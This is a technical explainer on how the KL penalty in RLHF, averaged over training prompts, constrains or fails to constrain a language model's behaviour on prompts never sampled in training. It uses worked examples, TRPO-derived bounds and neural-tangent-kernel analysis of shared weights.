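# Why a KL penalty averaged over training prompts leaves other prompts unconstrained

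## What does the KL penalty measure, and on which prompts?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers usually apply it to a model that has already been trained to predict text and imitate example answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any response a score. The language model then generates responses, and an optimiser changes its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most versions of RLHF subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the model as it was before RLHF. That penalty is averaged over the prompts used in training. The released model receives many other prompts, and whether the penalty constrains its responses to them depends first on what the penalty measures.

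### The objective

The language model under training is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. It is a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model that stays the same while the policy changes. It is most often the model as it stood after imitating example answers, though Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also serve. With these pieces, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, state the standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

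$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $D$ is the distribution of training prompts. In practice, $D$ is usually a finite list. Lambert gives 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT was modeled on, and about 10,000 for the last stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL.

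KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. On a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The *per-prompt KL* is zero when each response to the prompt has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The objective penalizes the *average KL*, which is the per-prompt KL averaged over $D$.

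### A worked prompt

Suppose a user asks whether a mole on their arm is dangerous, and only three responses are possible. Training has moved the policy toward the first.

| Response | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.470 | +0.376 |
| Asks for a description | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.693 | −0.104 |
| Says it is harmless | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.386 | −0.069 |

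The last column adds up to 0.203 nats. If the reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the others, the change raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.80. At $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is only 0.01. At $\beta=2$ it is 0.41, which is more than the 0.30 gain in reward, so the policy would have scored better without the change.

If the policy's distribution on this prompt could be set freely, the best one would be the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. At $\beta=1$, that puts 73% on the doctor response, 16% on the question and 11% on the reassurance. At $\beta=0.1$, it puts more than 99.99% on the doctor response. So a KL penalty can permit a large change even on a prompt that is sampled very often in training.

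The KL depends on the order of the two models. RLHF uses the *reverse KL*, which averages over the policy's own responses, as in the table. The *forward KL* averages over the reference model's responses and is 0.250 nats in this example. If the policy stopped calling the mole harmless and shifted that 5% to asking for a description, the reverse KL would be 0.295 nats and the forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL penalizes the policy lightly for dropping a response that the reference model gives, but heavily for adopting one that the reference model almost never gives. For example, putting half the probability on a response that the reference model gives once in a thousand times contributes about 3.1 nats. Reverse KL is also more practical, according to Liu and colleagues, because training already generates responses from the policy, whereas forward KL requires responses from the reference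 model.

### One training step

A real model has too many possible responses to list in such a table, so training estimates the KL from samples. Each training step draws a batch of prompts from $D$. The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Both the policy and the reference model then compute the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. For each token, the training code divides the policy's probability by the reference model's and takes the logarithm. It then sums these log-ratios over the response. Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the policy gave probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and the reference model gave 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The log-ratios are 0.405, 0 and 0.693, so the estimate is 1.10 nats. The code multiplies this estimate by $\beta$, subtracts the result from the reward, and updates the weights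 so that responses with a good net score become more likely.

Single estimates are noisy. In the mole example, four draws out of five would give +0.470, and the rest would give −0.693 or −1.386. The average approaches 0.203 over many draws.

The KL estimate therefore uses only the prompts in the batch and the policy's own responses to them. A prompt that training never draws (an *unsampled prompt*) contributes no term at any step, and what the average permits there depends only on the objective. Even on a sampled prompt, a response that the policy has stopped giving no longer appears among the samples, so the estimate reflects its disappearance only through the increased probability of the responses that replaced it.

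Common software has often used the estimate incorrectly in the update. Subtracting the summed log-ratio from the reward, as above, gives the correct gradient on average. Liu and colleagues prove that if the code instead treats the log-ratio as a loss and differentiates it, the expected gradient is zero. The reference model drops out of the gradient, and the term adds only noise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt, uses another formula, whose correction levels off as the policy moves away from the reference model. When a response is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the coefficient on the update back toward the reference model should be 4.6, but GRPO's is 0.99.

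*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested these variants by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Putting the log-ratio in the reward gave stable runs and better final scores than GRPO's version, both on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training domain. A larger $\beta$ lowered the scores both on mathematics and on the science questions. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show how far the policy's behaviour on the science questions had moved from the reference model's. They do show that a non-zero $\beta$ in a configuration file is weak evidence of a working penalty, even on $D$.

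### What the penalty is for

*A Comedy of Estimators* says the penalty is usually meant to prevent over-optimisation of the reward, drift in the language, and catastrophic forgetting (the loss of abilities from earlier training). Some of these goals require more of the penalty than others.

Over-optimisation arises because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so a policy optimised hard enough against it finds bad responses that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the result as collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. During training, the reward model scores responses only to the drawn prompts, so over-optimisation happens on those prompts. The penalty acts on the same prompts, and it can reduce over-optimisation there without constraining the policy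 on others. How much it helps is less settled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared runs with different penalties, using a second reward model as the measure of true quality. Quality depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL, not on the size of the penalty, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the run early, though the paper notes that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

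The KL penalty directly discourages garbled or oddly styled replies to the training prompts, but developers want readable replies to every prompt.

The claim that the KL penalty protects against forgetting assumes the most. If $D$ contains only mathematics problems, the average KL has no term for prompts that ask the model to translate Portuguese, or for dangerous requests that it usually refuses. The penalty can protect these behaviours only through its effect on the weights, which all prompts share. This may well happen, but it depends on how trained networks tend to behave, and the objective does not guarantee it.

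Some theoretical work avoids this difficulty by assuming that prompts in training and deployment come from the same distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), for example, defines $D$ as the prompt distribution for both training and deployment evaluation. This simplification is reasonable for studying reward errors, but it fails when a general assistant is trained only on mathematics prompts.

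### Current practice

Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty toward a reference model as of 2026. The penalty is less common in training for reasoning, where runs are much longer and the reward usually comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer or executes code. Such a program is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the models whose developers removed the penalty to let the policy explore further.

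Several recent recipes for coding and tool-using agents also omit the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open-weight model, removes the term from the model's reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 companion to the textbook, says that Moonshot's Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, sets $\beta$ to zero. Lambert, who worked on Tmax, reports that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but also lowered the reward.

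Other developers have kept the KL penalty, at least in part. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), runs without the penalty easily collapsed, and a $\beta$ of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A coefficient that small barely penalizes moving away from the reference model, so the result is stronger evidence that the penalty stabilizes training than that it preserves old behaviour.

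When training omits the reference penalty, updates are often limited instead by a constraint toward the *sampling policy*, the version of the model that generated the responses in the current batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the algorithm behind early RLHF, already described a KL penalty toward the previous policy, with a coefficient that doubled or halved to keep each update near a target size. Such constraints matter more now because large training systems generate responses on separate machines, with slightly different arithmetic and often with weights a few updates old. The batch then no longer accurately reflects the model being updated, and training can become unstable.

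Current methods mostly deal with this token by token. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops a token from the update when the probabilities under the trained and sampling policies differ too much and the update would widen the gap. Tmax uses this method with a threshold of 0.1. GLM-5 discards tokens whose probabilities under the training and generating systems differ by more than a factor of two. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the sharp cut-off with graded weighting, which weakens updates that move away from the sampling policy and strengthens those that move back toward it.

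A constraint of this kind differs from the reference penalty because it limits distance from the sampling policy, which is a recent copy of the policy being trained. The sampling policy moves as training goes on, so many small permitted steps can add up to a long distance from the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* observed that limiting each step makes this distance grow much more slowly, but such a limit does not cap the distance. Like the reference penalty, the constraint is calculated on drawn prompts and sampled responses.

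With $\beta=0$ and no other term for the reference model, the objective contains only the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such an objective makes no reference to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting. Whatever keeps the policy near the reference model on an unsampled prompt (the *anchor*) must then come from the starting weights and from how the network generalises. This anchor can be substantial. Lambert shows a healthy run of this type on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the KL to the reference model, logged but not penalised, rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

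GLM-5's developers found that training on one objective after another could weaken abilities the model had gained earlier, so they added a final stage in which the model learns to match its own earlier checkpoints. The prompts for that stage come from the training sets of the earlier stages.

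## What does an average over prompts permit on a prompt that is never sampled?

Suppose the policy is a table with one row per prompt. Each row holds the probabilities of all possible responses to that prompt, and the optimiser can change any row without changing the others. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can also change the model's responses to others. The table excludes this effect, so it shows what the objective alone requires on each prompt.

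### The best row for each prompt

An average over prompts is a weighted sum, so for the table the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x D(x)\,J_x(\pi),\qquad J_x(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $D(x)$, the weight of prompt $x$, is the probability that a training draw picks it. The score $J_x$ is the expected reward on that prompt minus $\beta$ times the per-prompt KL. Each $J_x$ depends on a single row, so the optimiser can solve the rows one at a time. The proofs in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rely on this and fix one prompt throughout.

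The best row is the reweighted reference distribution from the mole example. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves this in a few lines, starting from the formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

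$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. When this expression replaces the reward in $J_x$, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J_x(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the row equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers and proves uniqueness from the curvature of the KL term, for every $\beta$ above zero.

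In the mole example at $\beta=1$, the best possible score is 0.620. The example's policy has a reward of 0.80 and a KL penalty of 0.203, so its score is 0.597. The shortfall of 0.023 equals the policy's KL from the optimal policy.

The optimum never gives zero probability to a response that has some probability under the reference model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that restoring a tiny probability to a missing response changes the reward only in proportion to that probability, but reduces the KL by more. The optimum can still make the response extremely rare.

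### What the weight changes

The formula for $\pi^*$ does not contain $D(x)$, because multiplying $J_x$ by a positive number rescales the score of every row by the same factor and so leaves the best row unchanged. The same $\beta$ applies to the optimum for a prompt that makes up a tenth of training and for one that makes up a millionth.

The weight does determine how much the objective loses when the policy misses that optimum. Adding up the shortfalls over all prompts gives

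$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use this identity in their analysis of RLHF. For the mole prompt at $\beta=1$, a policy that always calls the mole harmless falls 2.23 short of the optimum on that prompt. The effect on the whole objective depends on how often the prompt comes up:

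| Weight of the prompt | Optimal probability of advising a doctor | Loss in the objective if the policy always says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 0.022 |
| 1 in 31,000 | 73% | 0.00007 |
| 1 in a million | 73% | 0.000002 |
| Zero | Any value | 0 |

If a prompt has zero weight in the average, any distribution over responses to it is optimal. Suppose two policies agree on all the training prompts, but on one unsampled prompt the first answers as the reference model would and the second gives dangerous advice. Both policies have the same $J$. *Direct Preference Optimization* accordingly states its solution only for prompts in $D$. The formula can be evaluated for other prompts, but the objective does not make the policy follow it there.

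$D(x)$ multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so they shrink at the same rate and are both zero on an unsampled prompt. If training dropped only the penalty, as setting $\beta=0$ does on a sampled prompt, the best policy for that prompt would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however strange. With the reward gone too, the objective has the same value whether the policy stays close to the reference model on that prompt or moves away from it.

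In a table that starts as a copy of the reference model, ordinary gradient training would never change the row for an unsampled prompt, because the gradient for that row is zero. The penalty has no effect on the row, which would be the same at $\beta=0$ as at $\beta=1$. In a network, updates for sampled prompts can still change behaviour on an unsampled prompt through the shared weights.

### Small weights in practice

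A prompt with a tiny positive weight has a definite optimum in theory, but training may never get near it. A run that makes 31,000 independent draws has a 97% chance of never sampling a prompt whose weight is one in a million. Averaged over many runs, the update to a prompt's row in the table is proportional to the prompt's weight, so a prompt with a thousandth of another's weight receives about a thousandth of the correction per step.

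Because prompts share the network's parameters, the network may also have to compromise between them. In an extreme case, it cannot tell two prompts apart and must refuse both at the same rate. Suppose the optimal refusal rate is 90% on the rarer prompt and 10% on the more common one. Under the shortfall formula, the best compromise is a weighted geometric mean of the two optimal distributions. If the prompts have equal weight, the network refuses half the time. If the rarer prompt has 1% of the weight, the network refuses both prompts 10.4% of the time, so the rarer prompt hardly affects the result.

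A guarantee about new prompts therefore needs an assumption about how well training covers them. If users send no prompt more than $C$ times as often as training draws it, the average KL over users' prompts is at most $C$ times the average over $D$, since each prompt's term grows by at most that factor. With $C=10$ and an average of 0.2 nats in training, the average over users' prompts is at most 2 nats. No finite $C$ exists if users send a prompt that has zero weight in $D$.

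Published guarantees contain conditions of this type. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends its guarantee to a new prompt distribution only if the training distribution covers the new one well. To illustrate the condition, the paper uses principal component analysis to compress embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) into a plot, comparing its training prompts with those of two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Such a plot can reveal a large mismatch, but overlap is weaker evidence of coverage, because the condition concerns the probabilities of prompts and the compression can hide rare kinds of prompts.

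*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the objective measured on a finite set of prompts and its true average. The part of the bound that comes from sampling prompts shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, and generating more responses to each prompt does not reduce it. With 10,000 prompts, $\beta=0.05$ and log-ratios capped at 10 in either direction, this part is about 0.027 at 95% confidence. But the bound concerns an average over the same distribution that supplied the prompts. If a prompt has probability one in a million under that distribution, behaviour on it could change completely and shift the average by only a few millionths.

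Tang and colleagues also allow the reward model's training prompts to differ from the evaluation prompts, and their bound on the resulting error includes a factor for the mismatch. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of evaluation and 0.01% of the preference data, with the prompts otherwise distributed alike, the factor is about 1.4. If it makes up a millionth of the preference data, the factor is about 10. If it never appears in the preference data, the factor is infinite, and they exclude this case by assumption.

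### What a low average KL allows

Developers often log the average KL during training, and a low value can look like proof that the policy has stayed close to the reference model everywhere. The strongest general conclusion comes from Markov's inequality. Since KL is never negative, for any threshold $t$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}_x\ge t\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}_x]}{t}$$

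where $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the per-prompt KL on prompt $x$. With an average of 0.2 nats, prompts with a KL of 20 nats or more can carry at most 1% of the total weight. This limits how common large changes can be on $D$, but leaves open which prompts they affect.

For a single prompt, the same reasoning gives $\mathrm{KL}_x\le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}_x]/D(x)$. If the average is 0.2 nats and the prompt is one of 31,000 equally likely ones, its KL can be as high as 6,200 nats. If the prompt has zero weight, the average does not bound its KL.

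A limit of 6,200 nats is useless because a complete reversal of behaviour can require far less. Suppose the reference model gives some response with probability one in a billion, and the policy gives it almost every time. The per-prompt KL is then about $\ln(10^9)$, or 20.7 nats. On a prompt of weight one in a million, this adds about 0.00002 nats to the average, raising 0.2 to 0.20002. Even an average of 0.01 nats allows such a reversal on one prompt in about 2,070, if the policy matches the reference model on the rest.

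Even on a sampled prompt, the reward could outweigh the KL penalty for a change of this size. At $\beta=0.05$, if one response scores 1 point above all the others, the optimal policy multiplies its reference probability by $\exp(20)$, or about 485 million, before rescaling. That raises a probability of one in a billion to about 33%. Reinforcement learning would rarely find such a response directly, because the policy must produce it before the reward model can score it. On a rare prompt, the change is more likely to come from weight updates that training made for other reasons.

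A limit on the *maximum KL*, the largest per-prompt KL over all prompts, would be much more informative. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability can change by more than the square root of half the KL. If the maximum KL were 0.01 nats, no response to any prompt could have gained or lost more than 7.1 percentage points of probability.

The average KL does not determine the maximum KL over contexts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this with a short example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, one context (a prompt plus the tokens generated so far) occurs with probability $p$. Two policies have a KL divergence of 1 nat in that context and agree in all others. The average KL is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum stays at 1 nat. Li and colleagues compare the policy under training with the copy that generates its responses,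 but the argument holds for any pair of policies.

### Where the average came from

The choice between average and maximum KL arose before RLHF, in reinforcement learning for simulated robots. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in a series of limited steps. The policy observes a *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

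TRPO collects experience with the current policy and uses it to estimate how well a changed policy would do. The estimate assumes that the changed policy would visit the same states as before. In reality it may visit others, where the estimate could be wrong. Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound that allows for this:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

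Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $L$ is the estimate, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The constant $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any action in any state is better or worse than the old policy's average in that state. In the theory behind TRPO, the penalty uses the maximum KL over all states, so it constrains the policy even in states that the policy never visits.

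The penalty was too severe to use. With $\gamma=0.99$, for instance, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, which allows only very small steps. Schulman and colleagues first replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the maximum KL, but this imposes a constraint at every state, and they judged it "impractical to solve due to the large number of constraints". They then limited the average KL over the states the old policy visits instead, and called this a heuristic approximation.

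They reported that the average had a similar effect to the maximum, but the version with the maximum was tractable only on cart-pole, a task in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. There they used a linear policy with six parameters, and the version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, which they attributed to its stricter constraint. The comparison measured reward, which depends only on the states the policy reaches while balancing the pole, so it did not test whether the average also preserved the policy's behaviour in other states.

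*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) explains the problems with the maximum more fully. Nobody can calculate the maximum when the full set of states is unknown, and it may be far stricter than necessary when the set is large. The paper proves a bound that uses an average instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for tasks with safety limits. It builds on the earlier result and gives TRPO's average constraint its own proof.

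The proof works because a new policy can reach states that the old policy doesn't visit only by first acting differently in states that the old policy does visit. The average change in behaviour on the old policy's states therefore limits how much the distribution of visited states can shift. Achiam and colleagues used this to show that a step with average KL at most $\delta$ cannot lower the expected total reward by more than $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest expected advantage or disadvantage, over all states, of the new policy's actions compared with the old policy's. At $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the guarantee is loose. It also still depends on a maximum over all states, through $\epsilon$.

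This argument gives no guarantee for an unsampled prompt. A robot reaches a new state only by changing its earlier behaviour, but a user can give a language model a new prompt even if the model's responses to the training prompts have not changed. The proof also bounds the total reward from a fixed distribution of starting states. In RLHF that distribution is $D$, which gives the unsampled prompt no weight, so a disastrous response to it would not reduce that total.

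### How far the maximum exceeded the limit

Zhang, Li and Li (2020), in *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, compared the average and maximum KL on simulated robot tasks. They ran TRPO with the average limited to 0.01 nats. In each iteration they set aside 2,048 transitions (single steps of experience), computed the KL between the old and new policies in each of those states, and recorded the largest. It reached up to two orders of magnitude above the limit, or roughly 1 nat. The limit allows even larger values, since the mean over 2,048 states can be 0.01 nats when one state has a KL of about 20 nats and the rest are near zero.

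The held-out states came from running the policy, so the maximum over all states, including those the policy never reached, could have been even higher. But the tasks used Gaussian distributions over continuous movements, so the gap may be a different size in language models.

Zhang and colleagues' method computes a target distribution for each sampled state, close to the old distribution, and then trains the network to match these targets. The maximum KL on the held-out states stayed within the limits they had set. This is some evidence that constraining each sampled state can also limit the KL on similar states. The average constraint did this less reliably. The targets covered only the sampled states, so the KL stayed within the limits on the held-out states because of how the network generalised.

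The same question applies to language models. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* restates TRPO's constraint as a limit on the expected divergence, summed over the tokens of responses that the sampling policy generates. Li and colleagues argue that controlling this average is not enough to guarantee improvement on long responses. For a response of 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in a reward that cannot exceed 1. Their tighter bounds reduce the error to 8.2, or 4.1 with a separate measure of divergence. Both are still above 1, so a useful guarantee requires smaller divergences.

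Like the token-level methods already described, two others do not rely on an average. Li and colleagues discard a whole response from the update if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. *TROLL* (2025) replaces the distribution at each output token with the nearest one within a set KL of the previous policy's distribution. These methods can catch a large change that an average would dilute, but only on prompts sampled during training.

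### A limit on each step and a fixed reference

TRPO's limit applies to each step, as do the constraints in current recipes that keep the policy close to the sampling policy. Zhang and colleagues' measurements therefore cover single updates and do not show how far a policy drifts from its starting point over a whole run.

The table shows exactly how such steps accumulate. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a step that maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL from the policy that generated the data. The solution has the same form as before, except that $\exp(r/\beta)$ multiplies the latest policy's probabilities rather than the reference model's. After $K$ steps with the same reward, the total factor is $\exp(Kr/\beta)$, so the resulting policy is the optimum for a fixed reference with coefficient $\beta/K$.

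On the mole prompt with $\beta=10$, the first step raises the probability of advising a doctor from 50% to 52.5%, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats from the reference model. No later step has a larger divergence from the policy before it. After 100 steps, the probability exceeds 99.99%, and the policy is 0.69 nats from the reference model. With a penalty toward the fixed reference at the same $\beta$, the optimum would have stayed at 52.5%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that algorithms which replace the reference with the previous round's policy are in effect optimising the reward without a KL penalty. Their own method keeps the starting model as the reference throughout.

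## How do shared weights carry drift, and the penalty, to other prompts?

In the table, the row for an unsampled prompt never changes, so it matches the reference model only if training started from that model. Suppose instead that a run starts from one checkpoint and uses an earlier one as the reference. On a dangerous request that training never samples, the starting checkpoint refuses 99% of the time and the reference refuses 90%. The refusal rate in that row stays at 99% throughout the run, and the penalty does not move it toward 90%.

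*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses natural policy gradient, an algorithm that rescales the gradient so that rarely visited states change as fast as common ones. Even this algorithm leaves an unvisited state unchanged, because it has no gradient to rescale. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would still slowly flatten the probabilities in an unsampled row, and the KL penalty would not stop it.

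### The route from one prompt to another

In a network, an update for one prompt changes the responses to another to the extent that both depend on the same weights. To measure this, let $g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the list of how much each weight affects the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *empirical neural tangent kernel* is the inner product of two such lists:

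$$K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=g(x,y)\cdot g(x',y')$$

If $K$ is positive, a small step that makes $y'$ more likely on $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on $x$. If $K$ is negative, the step makes $y$ less likely, and if $K$ is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the probability of $y$.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the kernel to split the change on a prompt into contributions from every training prompt. With the log-ratio subtracted from the reward, as in the standard objective, very small gradient steps give

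$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{x'}D(x')\;\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\Big[r(x',y')-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x')},\;K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is taken over the policy's responses to the training prompt $x'$. The prompt $x$ on the left can be any prompt, including one never sampled during training.

The reward and the penalty therefore both affect the policy on $x$ through the kernel. If the kernel between $x$ and every training prompt is zero, neither has any effect, and the policy on $x$ stays at its starting point, as it does in the table. If the kernel is large, both can change the policy on $x$, but the reward acts first. When a run starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, so the penalty doesn't pull on any prompt, while the reward already moves the policy on $x$. The penalty starts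 to pull only after the policy has drifted on the training prompts, and the direction of its pull depends on that drift, regardless of how the policy has changed on $x$.

Li and colleagues tested the route through shared weights on a transformer that multiplies single digits and has about 100,000 weights. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the grading program accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted responses on an average prompt.

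When each wrong answer earned reward on only one prompt, training cut this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64 prompts, the share ended at about 16%, with wide variation between runs. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues then gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer. Each doubling of the number of prompts on which the same wrong answer earned reward had raised the share by 2.1 points with shared weights, but raised it by only 0.2 points with separate copies. When each wrong answer earned reward on only one prompt, the share fell to a similarly low level with or without shared weights. Sharing still cut the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by a further factor of about 2.7 on a typical prompt, which fits the theory that training on the 63 prompts where the answer earned no reward lowers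 its probability.

All 64 prompts were in training, so the experiment shows how sampled prompts influence each other. It is still good evidence that this influence comes from shared weights, since using separate copies of the weights removed it without changing the architecture. The influence can be positive or negative. At the start of training, about 13% of the kernel entries linking a wrong answer on one prompt to the same answer on another were negative.

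In larger models, the kernel may be positive for most pairs of prompts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into two parts. The first is the similarity between the two contexts' features, the internal values that the output layer uses to score each possible next token. The second comes from the weights that produce those features. Across different samples, the features had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, respectively, so the similarity was positive for every pair measured.

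Tomihari proves that if these similarities are never negative and a sampled token earns a positive score, the feature part of the update raises that token more than any other in every context, including contexts where the token makes no sense. By the same reasoning, when the penalty pushes a token down on one prompt, it pushes the token down on others too. The other part of the kernel distinguishes between contexts, and Tomihari argues that effective learning depends on it. High feature similarity is therefore a reason to expect the penalty to have some effect on unsampled prompts, but a poor guide to whether that effect reverses the particular change that training made there.

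### How much drift a small average allows

The kernel describes one small step. To compare the total drift on two prompts, let $d$ be the difference between the policy's weights and the reference model's. The KL on a prompt is zero at $d=0$ and can never be negative, so its slope there is also zero. For small changes the leading term is therefore quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}_x\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F(x)\,d,\qquad F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\,g(x,y)^\top\big]$$

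$F(x)$ is the *Fisher matrix* for prompt $x$, calculated at the reference weights. It assigns a large value to weight changes that alter the responses to $x$, and zero to changes that leave them alone. Reverse and forward KL agree to this order. Averaging over training prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\mathrm{KL}_x]\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F_D\,d,\qquad F_D=\sum_x D(x)F(x)$$

The average KL then limits the drift on $x$ for every small weight change only if there is a constant $C$ such that

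$$d^\top F(x)\,d\;\le\;C\,d^\top F_D\,d\quad\text{for every }d$$

In that case the KL on $x$ is at most $C$ times the average. For a sampled prompt, $C=1/D(x)$ always works, because $D(x)F(x)$ is one of the terms in $F_D$. This is the table's limit for a single prompt. Shared weights can give a much tighter limit than the table does, since $C$ can be finite even for a prompt with zero weight.

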